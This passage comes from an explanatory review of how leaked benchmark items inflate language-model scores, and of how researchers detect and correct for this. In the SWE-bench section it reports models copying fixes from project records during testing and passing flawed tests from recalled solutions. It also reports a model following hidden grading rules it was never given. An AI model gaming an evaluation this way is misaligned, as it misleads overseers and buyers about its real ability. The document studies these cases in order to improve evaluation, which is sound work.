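*P*(*T*) ≈ exp[−*E*(*T* − 1) − *A*(*T*^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)]

If *E* is above zero, some risk of an error remains at every token, so the chance of reciting a solution perfectly falls exponentially with length. If *E* is about zero, the risk keeps shrinking, and the result depends on α. When α is less than 1, the risk shrinks too slowly to stop the chance of a perfect recitation from falling towards zero. When α is greater than 1, the risk shrinks fast enough that this chance levels off above zero, however long the solution is.

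A model that works out its answer should be able to phrase a step differently and still finish the calculation, but a model that can only recite can't recover once it departs from the memorized text. A steep drop in score at higher temperatures is therefore a plausible sign of recitation. However, these models could solve hardly any MATH problems without contamination, so the experiment had almost no calculated answers for comparison. High temperatures also cause errors in calculations. And a capable model that starts by reciting might recover by working out the rest, which these small models couldn't do.

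### Dilution and forgetting

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained models on up to 16 times the standard amount of text, adding only new text. The extra text reduced the loss on MATH for uncontaminated models. It increased the loss for heavily contaminated ones, because the planted copies became a smaller share of their training data. The extra text began to increase the loss at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter one.

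On multiple-choice tests, smaller doses are enough to raise scores. Bordt and colleagues planted questions from seven benchmarks in models trained at the standard ratio, with these results:

| Parameters | Never planted | Planted 4 times | Planted 12 times | Planted 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

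More text weakened the effect here too. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when the model was trained on twice the standard amount of text, but made no measurable difference at 15 times the standard amount.

To study forgetting, the researchers planted questions only during one early stretch of training, then continued with clean text. After five more stretches of the same length, the model did no better on the planted questions than on unseen ones, even when it had seen the planted questions 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, but 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after the same amount of further training.

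The effect of contamination also faded in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues added four benchmarks, four times each, to the training data of OLMo-7B, a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model. This raised its scores by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had gone after 13% of the remaining training. New text seems important to this decline. When they trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the effect never faded completely.

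Weight decay explains part of the forgetting. Each training step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, the direct contribution of an early update shrinks to about 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps. The models forgot faster than this, and they still forgot without weight decay, though more slowly. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the decay alone that Llama 3 405B, a model far larger than any they trained, has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. The estimate is rough because early examples also influence what a model learns later.

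*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested dilution on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With 100 billion tokens of training text, a single copy of the test items raised scores on three of the tests. The effect of repeated copies grew more slowly with 500 billion tokens, and the larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. A 1-billion-parameter model that saw the test items only in the first quarter of training hadn't memorized them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter remembered more than one that saw them throughout. Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread evenly over training had the largest effect, but they also found that early questions had the least.

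### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after a leak

After this initial training, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems. This reduced the loss on the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, and increased it for those that had seen more than ten. Yet in 14 of 17 cases it reduced the loss on problems with altered numbers, which were new to the models. The fine-tuning had taught the models something about this kind of problem while overwriting the stored solutions. A lower test score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that a model has lost stored answers rather than ability.

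Fine-tuning can also restore the score advantage from leaked test items after it seems to have faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) took four finished models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they added five copies of two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises), near the start of this training. By the end, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same. The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on clean practice problems, and the contaminated ones scored higher, mostly by 2 to 4 points.

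This is compatible with the overwriting that Schaeffer and colleagues saw. Five copies is a small number by their standard, and Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models with clean ones, not with the contaminated models' earlier results.

Kocyigit and Yildirim also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own attempts at each problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. The contaminated models again scored higher on the leaked tests. After fine-tuning, they scored higher only on those tests, but after reinforcement learning they also scored higher, by a smaller margin, on two others, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill.

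That conclusion is tentative. HumanEval is a separate test, but GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so it contains many close variants of the planted items. The gaps are also small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and two equally good models that each solve about half of them could differ by nearly 4 points by chance.

### The effect of exposure when the answer can't be worked out

In most benchmarks, a model that has seen an answer might also have been able to work it out. *LeakScale* (Singh, September 2026) rules this out with 2,048 invented tasks that nobody could solve by reasoning. Each task describes a database query or a Python function with one value missing, and gives an arbitrary key and four possible values. Only a private list pairs each key with its correct value, so a model that hasn't seen the list has a 25% chance of being right.

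Singh tested two existing models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, as follows:

1. For each type of task, Singh divided the tasks into two equal halves, A and B.
2. One adapter learned the answers for half A and another learned those for half B, seeing each answer 64 times. The rest of their training was nearly identical.
3. Both adapters then attempted every task. For each one, Singh subtracted the accuracy of the adapter that hadn't seen the answer from that of the adapter that had.

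The average of these differences is the causal effect of exposure. Because each task is compared with itself, the effect can't arise because the leaked tasks happened to be easier. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as expected. Exposure raised it in all four combinations of model and task type:

| Model | Task type | Gain on the original task | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming the data fields |
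|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 7.2 points | 7.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database | 10.7 points | 10.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 4.3 points | 4.1 points | 4.5 points |

The largest gain is what we would expect if a model had stored roughly one answer in seven and guessed the rest. The gains on altered tasks show that models can retrieve a stored answer after the wording changes, but the key stayed the same in every version, so they could still use it for retrieval.

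The experiment shows that exposure alone can raise a score. The size of the gain is a weaker guide to what happens on ordinary benchmarks, because it depends on choices such as how strongly Singh applied the adapters. Singh also notes that the experiment measures deliberate exposure after pretraining, not the average effect of leaks from the web.

### Degrees of exposure

A model can meet a test item in training in several ways. For a test that asks for 13 × 13, they might look like this:

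| Exposure | Example in the training data | Does it contain the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | "What is 13 × 13?" | No |
| Question with answer | "13 × 13 = 169" | Yes |
| Close variant | "A square with sides of 13 has an area of 169" | Yes, in another form |
| Same kind of task | "17 × 14 = 170 + 68 = 238" | No, but it shows a method |

A model trained on a test question without its answer has no answer to retrieve, though the wording may become familiar. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Minhao Jiang and others added either the questions alone or the questions with their answers to the training data, and found significant gains when they included the answers. A match between training text and a benchmark is therefore not enough to show that an answer leaked. For example, Bordt and colleagues found a web page that contained a test question about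 insulating an icehouse and listed all four options.

When models see exact questions with their answers, at least in pretraining, they mainly memorize them. The MATH models could recite solutions but couldn't solve the problems when the numbers changed. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, models that had seen some test items improved little or not at all on others from the same test. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to, models that had seen items in multiple-choice form got worse at the fill-in-the-blank versions as the number of copies increased.

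Results for close variants are mixed. When Wei and colleagues planted paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, their models couldn't answer the originals. But when Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four existing models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, all four improved on the English originals, with Mistral 7B rising from 57.7% to 69.0%. The results may differ because of how capable the models were beforehand, since a model has to connect two wordings of the same question. However, Abbas and colleagues didn't hold out any questions for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the test's format.

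In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned the model Olmo 3 on copies or variants of one half, held out the other, and tested the model on both. The training examples included worked reasoning from a stronger model.

| Benchmark and training | Half used for training | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
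|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, newly generated variants | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, variants | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, the model improved as much on the unseen half as on the half it had trained on. It can't have retrieved the answers to the unseen half, so it must have learned something about how to do MuSR problems. On MBPP, exact copies helped mostly with the copied items, while variants helped about equally with both halves. The variants also raised the score on HumanEval, a related test. Text that resembled the test items without duplicating them didn't clearly raise the score on MuSR or MBPP.

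The paper calls a gain that reaches other items in the same benchmark but not related benchmarks "shallow generalization". Such a gain is a real improvement if the score is meant to predict performance on more problems like MuSR's, but it makes the score too high as a measure of reasoning in general. The evidence that the MuSR gain didn't spread further is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test and might have failed to improve for other reasons.

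Close variants of test items are common in real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data, and found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems from the programming site Codeforces. Their count includes more general problems that would teach a model to solve the test item. Some of these matches are ordinary study material, because MBPP includes basic exercises, such as flattening a nested list, that any collection of programming lessons would cover.

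To estimate the effect of a realistic amount of contamination, the researchers mixed four variants of each of 125 MuSR items into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than models fine-tuned without the variants. The rate of four variants per item in 10,000 examples came from MBPP, since the researchers found no MuSR variants in Olmo's data. Because they applied this rate to 125 items at once, 5% of the examples were MuSR problems, a large share for one benchmark.

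### How far the results extend to the largest models

In these experiments, the largest model pretrained from scratch had 8 billion parameters, and the largest fine-tuned model had 31 billion. Across the sizes tested, more copies of the test items had a larger effect, larger models needed fewer copies, and fresh text weakened the effect. It is reasonable to expect the same patterns in models larger than these, but not the same numbers.

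MATH scores jumped at 100 copies, but that number is not a general threshold. One copy of MATH makes up about one in 5,000 training tokens for the 344-million-parameter model, but only about one in 10 million for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The larger model would also memorize more readily, which would counteract this dilution. When Bordt and colleagues increased model size and training text together, the effect of contamination showed no steady trend.

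Dilution also gives less protection against leaks late in training. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses much less data, so a leaked test can make up a larger share of that data, and the model sees little new text afterward. A developer therefore can't rely on a model of any size to forget the test.

The largest models also differ from the MATH models in that they can solve many test problems without having seen them. A stored answer raises the score only on a problem that the model would otherwise get wrong. Storing every answer perfectly would therefore add 100 points to the score of a model that could solve none of the problems, but only 5 points to the score of a model that could already solve 95% of them.

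## How to read the scores of models that may have seen the test

The researchers who planted test questions knew what their models had seen. Developers rarely publish the training data of released models, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in a model's output. They can hide part of a test question and ask the model to fill it in, check whether it recites test questions, or compare its scores on old questions with its scores on new or altered ones.

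### An audit of six models

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, a March 2026 audit of six models, used 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. It first searched the web for the opening of each question, and flagged the question if the top five results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions, from 10.3% in the humanities to 18.1% in science and mathematics. The rates for single subjects, such as 66.7% for philosophy, are based on only nine questions each. Finding a question online doesn't show that any particular model trained on it.

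The audit estimates the resulting gain in accuracy at about 4 percentage points. The researchers calculated this figure rather than measuring it, by multiplying the models' accuracy (0.74) by the share of flagged questions (0.138) and a fixed factor of 0.4. The result would be the same for a model with the same accuracy that had never seen any of the questions.

Next, the researchers hid parts of the questions. In one task, they told the model the correct answer, hid one of the wrong options and asked for its exact text. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that earlier research found GPT-4 could guess missing MMLU options 57% of the time. In the other task, the researchers hid one long word in the question itself.

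Finally, they had GPT-4o write two versions of each of 100 other MMLU questions, a paraphrase and an indirect version that described the people or things in the question instead of naming them. The table gives the results of both experiments.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased | Accuracy, indirect | Hidden option, exact | Hidden option, at least half the words | Hidden word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
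| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 15.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 19.9% | 43.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 13.1% | 37.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21.4% | 42.7% | 57.8% |

The audit counts a question as memorized if the model supplied either the hidden word or at least half the words of the hidden option. On average, 72.5% of questions met this criterion, but many of the successes could be ordinary guesses. If a question asks which planet has the most known moons, and the visible options are Saturn, Mars and Venus, a model that has never seen the question might well guess that the hidden option is Jupiter. A hidden word is often even easier to guess, as in "Plants turn sunlight into chemical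 ___". The audit compares the models with picking words at random, which is far too low a baseline.

A better comparison is with questions that the model can't have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the hidden-option task, using three existing benchmarks and newly generated questions. All three models guessed correctly much less often on the new questions. This supports the idea that they had seen some of the old ones, although the old options may also have been easier to predict. The researchers suspect that some of the new questions contained patterns that helped the models guess. For instance, if the visible options are 10, 20 and 30, then 40 is a good guess for the fourth.

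DeepSeek-R1's results are odd. It supplied none of the hidden words, while the other models supplied at least half, and its accuracy on the original questions was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The audit attributes this to the model having stored the gist of MMLU but not the wording. A problem with how the researchers extracted its answers seems more likely, because R1 writes out long chains of reasoning, which could prevent an exact match but easily include half the words of an option.

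The rewriting experiment is also hard to interpret. Average accuracy fell by 7 points on the indirect questions, but describing something instead of naming it can make a question harder for anyone. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model that didn't do worse on them. The audit is inconsistent about the size of the drop. It gives the average accuracy on the original questions as 61.5% when broken down by model and 66.0% when broken down by subject, and the second figure would make the drop 11.5 points.

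An older experiment shows how to separate the effects of memorization and difficulty on a model's score. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (*Elephants Never Forget*, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 data tables, such as measurements of iris flowers, and asked them to predict one column. They then made small changes to the numbers and format that left the task essentially the same. Average accuracy fell by 6 points on tables the models had memorized but didn't change on tables released after their training, so the changes hadn't simply made the task harder.

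### Reciting the test

A model that completes a test question from its opening words may have memorized the question, or the rest may be easy to predict. Completion is stronger evidence of memorization when the missing text contains arbitrary details. Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could write out the entire Iris dataset, whose exact measurements nobody could guess. They point out that success on such a test is definitive evidence of memorization, but that failure is only weak evidence against it, because a different prompt might have brought out the memorized text.

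In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported a strict version of this test on four base models (pretrained but not fine-tuned). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another item, not in the prompt, as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, with any options or context, and the reference answer.

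ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 96.3% of HumanEval's programming problems, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K's mathematics problems. It often wrote them in the test's order and reproduced a misspelling of "example" from HumanEval. MiMo-V2.5-Base recited 73.8% of HumanEval, while the other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base, recited less than 10%.

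Even this test can wrongly suggest a leak. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that has read one sentence can often write the other. All four models produced between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande's items, and the researchers don't count these as evidence of a leak.

Recitation is harder to use as a test on a finished chatbot, which usually stops after answering. For its 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it learned what worked. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one bug from a snippet of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a third from little more than its ID number. All three had therefore seen at least some of the benchmark,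 but the examples don't show how much.

### Old, new and altered questions

A sharp drop in accuracy on material from after a model's training is another sign that its answers on older material came from memory. Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the next day's value of the Nasdaq stock index from the previous 20 days. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which its training data covered. For 2022, which the data didn't cover, the error was 1.30%, slightly worse than the 1.20% it would have got by repeating the previous day's value.

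Two well-known experiments from 2024 compared models' scores on GSM8K, a set of math problems, with their scores on similar problems. GSM1k used new problems written in the same style, while GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in the original ones. Some models did worse on the new or altered problems. More direct evidence of leaks has since come from ERNIE, which wrote out GSM8K problems together with their worked solutions.

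For code, *AlgoBench* (2026) tests both the effect of a problem's age and the effect of altering it. GPT-4o, now an old model, solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. On altered versions, its score fell by 38.2 points for the 2020 problems and 23.1 points for the 2024 ones, to about 44% and 41%.

The 23-point gap on the 2024 problems suggests that altering a problem makes it considerably harder, even if the model hasn't memorized the original. If alteration adds about the same difficulty to each year's problems, the other 15 points of the 2020 gap reflect an advantage on the older originals, and memorization is the obvious explanation. The 15-point estimate would be too low if some of the 2024 problems had also leaked.

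Newer models also lose points when researchers alter familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from another programming benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. We can't tell how much of these drops is due to added difficulty without a similar set of altered tasks whose originals the models had never seen.

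Altering a task so that the stored answer becomes wrong is more informative. The same researchers tested Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks have hidden grading rules. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model appeared to state a rule it had not been given, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, who first reported this behavior, had also edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the rule, which extra difficulty wouldn't explain.

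### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bugs and requests in public software projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because of leaks and the quality of the tests.

OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of its earlier models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best score at the time, 80.9%, left little room for legitimate improvement.

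Exposure to the original fix can help a model pass a flawed test. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't clear from the task description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit of that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's lower count was 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

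According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The models found these answers during the test, so this is lookup without contamination.

Flaws in a test can also make scores too low. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked the questions and grading of leading physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol had a reported score of about 32% on one of them but scored over 87% on the questions the experts kept. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so the difference isn't an exact measure of how much the flaws lowered the score.

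### Correcting a score for stored answers

The earlier mixture formula gives a system's score, *s*, from the share of test items it has stored (π), its success rate on those items (*m*) and its success rate on the others (*g*). Rearranging it gives an estimate of how the system would do on fresh items:

*g* = (*s* − π*m*) / (1 − π)

For a model that scores 90% and always reproduces its stored answers correctly (*m* = 1), the formula gives:

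| Share stored (π) | Calculation | Success rate on other items (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 75% |
| 0.875 | 0.025 / 0.125 | 20% |

To use the formula, a tester has to know π and *m*, and small errors in either change the estimate a lot when most of the test has leaked. In the last row, lowering π from 0.875 to 0.85 raises the estimate from 20% to 33%. Lowering *m* from 100% to 95% instead raises it to 55%.

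The formula gives a fair estimate for fresh items only if the items the model hasn't stored are as hard as the rest of the domain. Suppose a model has stored 60% of a test, all easy items that it could have solved anyway, and gets 75% of the other, harder items right. Without the leak it would still have scored 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90%. Its score of 90% is accurate, and lowering it to 75% would understate the model's ability.

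More generally, if *c* is the share of the stored items that the model would have got right without the leak, the leak raises its score by π(*m* − *c*). The correction assumes that *c* equals *g*, which is reasonable if the leaked items are a random sample of the test.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a harsher "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every recited item as wrong. Readers can calculate from its figures how ERNIE did on the items it didn't recite.

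| Benchmark | Share recited | Reported score | Score with recited items marked wrong | Score on the items not recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

Marking recited items wrong treats the model as if it could have solved none of them, so the resulting score is a useful lower limit but a poor estimate of ability. On GSM8K, ERNIE got 86% of the unrecited problems right, so it could probably have solved most of the others too. The leak seems to have mattered more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE's reported score there was about 8 points above the best of the other three models, but its score on the questions it didn't recite was about the same as their scores on the whole test.

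The model may also have memorized answers to unrecited items without this method revealing them, which would make the last column too high. On GPQA, ERNIE recited the question for 44.6% of the items, though often without all the options or the correct answer. Excluding all of those items gives a score of 52%, so a stricter definition of "unrecited" makes little difference there.

### What a leaked score means in four cases

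How much a leak matters depends on what the score is for.

Sometimes a test covers the whole domain, as when a company tests a leap-year program on every year it needs. On the behaviorist and predictive views, a perfect score is then enough to show that the program can identify leap years, even if it stored the answers. Someone who holds the constitutive view can deny that the program knows how to work out leap years, but the company can still use it. Few language-model benchmarks cover everything their users need in this way. Hardly anyone, for example, needs the answers to the particular questions in MMLU.

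When a test measures recall of facts, like the earlier question about the capital of Austria, even someone who holds the constitutive view can accept a stored answer. But a model that has stored only "the answer is B" doesn't know the fact, and shuffling the options would reveal this. A leak can also make the score a poor guide to what else the model knows, because a model trained on a trivia test may know those answers and far fewer others. A behaviorist and a defender of the predictive view would therefore both want questions the model hadn't seen.

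On all three views, *g* is a better measure than the reported score of whether a model can solve new problems. The views differ on what a high *g* shows. On the predictive view, nothing more is needed if the fresh items are a fair sample of the problems that matter. A behaviorist would add that the model has the competence. On the constitutive view, whether the model has the competence also depends on how it solved the fresh problems, since it might have adapted the nearest stored example, as a nearest-neighbor system does.

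In the last case, a buyer only wants to know which model is better. If all the models have stored the same share π of the test and recall it equally well, a leak leaves their order unchanged but multiplies the gaps between their scores by 1 − π. Two models that get 80% and 60% of fresh items right would score 90% and 80% after storing half the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues, in statistical terms, that exposure makes an item less useful for telling models apart.

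Small gaps between models' scores are unreliable even if no model has seen the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning they no longer separated the top models well. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

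If the models have stored different shares of the test, their ranking can change. A model that has stored nothing and gets 85% of fresh items right scores 85%. One that has stored 60% of the test and gets 70% of the rest right scores 88%. On the behaviorist and predictive views, the first model should rank higher. Someone who holds the constitutive view would also want to know whether the first model worked out its answers, and might not call even a correct ranking a measurement of ability.

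There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* notes that models scored lower and ranked differently on a version of MMLU rebuilt to avoid leaked questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE had the highest average of the four base models, 85.2%, but fell to last place with 68.6% when the researchers marked the items it had recited as wrong.

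ERNIE's fall is mostly a result of that marking, though. If each model were scored only on the items it didn't recite, ERNIE would still be first, with about 84% against 80% or less for the others. This is probably too generous to ERNIE, which may have stored items it didn't recite. Its true place among the four is therefore uncertain, and testing them on fresh questions would be the best way to settle it.

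Developers can also change the rankings by training a model on similar tasks, without using any test items. Fresh items from the same benchmark wouldn't expose this, because the training helps with those too, as it did on MuSR. Unless the buyer needs the model for that kind of task, it is better to compare the models on a test their developers haven't prepared them for.

### When a clean test predicts badly

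In the November 2026 trial of models on Epoch AI's own work, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Neither this gap nor the trial's other results are evidence of contamination. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that the work tasks require extra skills, such as gathering context and using tools, and that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade.

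The gap may also depend heavily on a few tasks. Epoch's first round, in October, had only 11 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round was the same size and weighted its tasks equally, 17 points would equal just under two tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first on another new test based on professional work, with 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and biology, but rates it poorly at software engineering.

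A single index can hide such differences, as it did for an earlier pair of models from the same companies. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A buyer who used the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

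*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* corrected flaws in physics benchmarks and concluded that leading models are very good at well-defined physics problems with known answers. It then tested GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics, but the agents didn't fully solve any of them.
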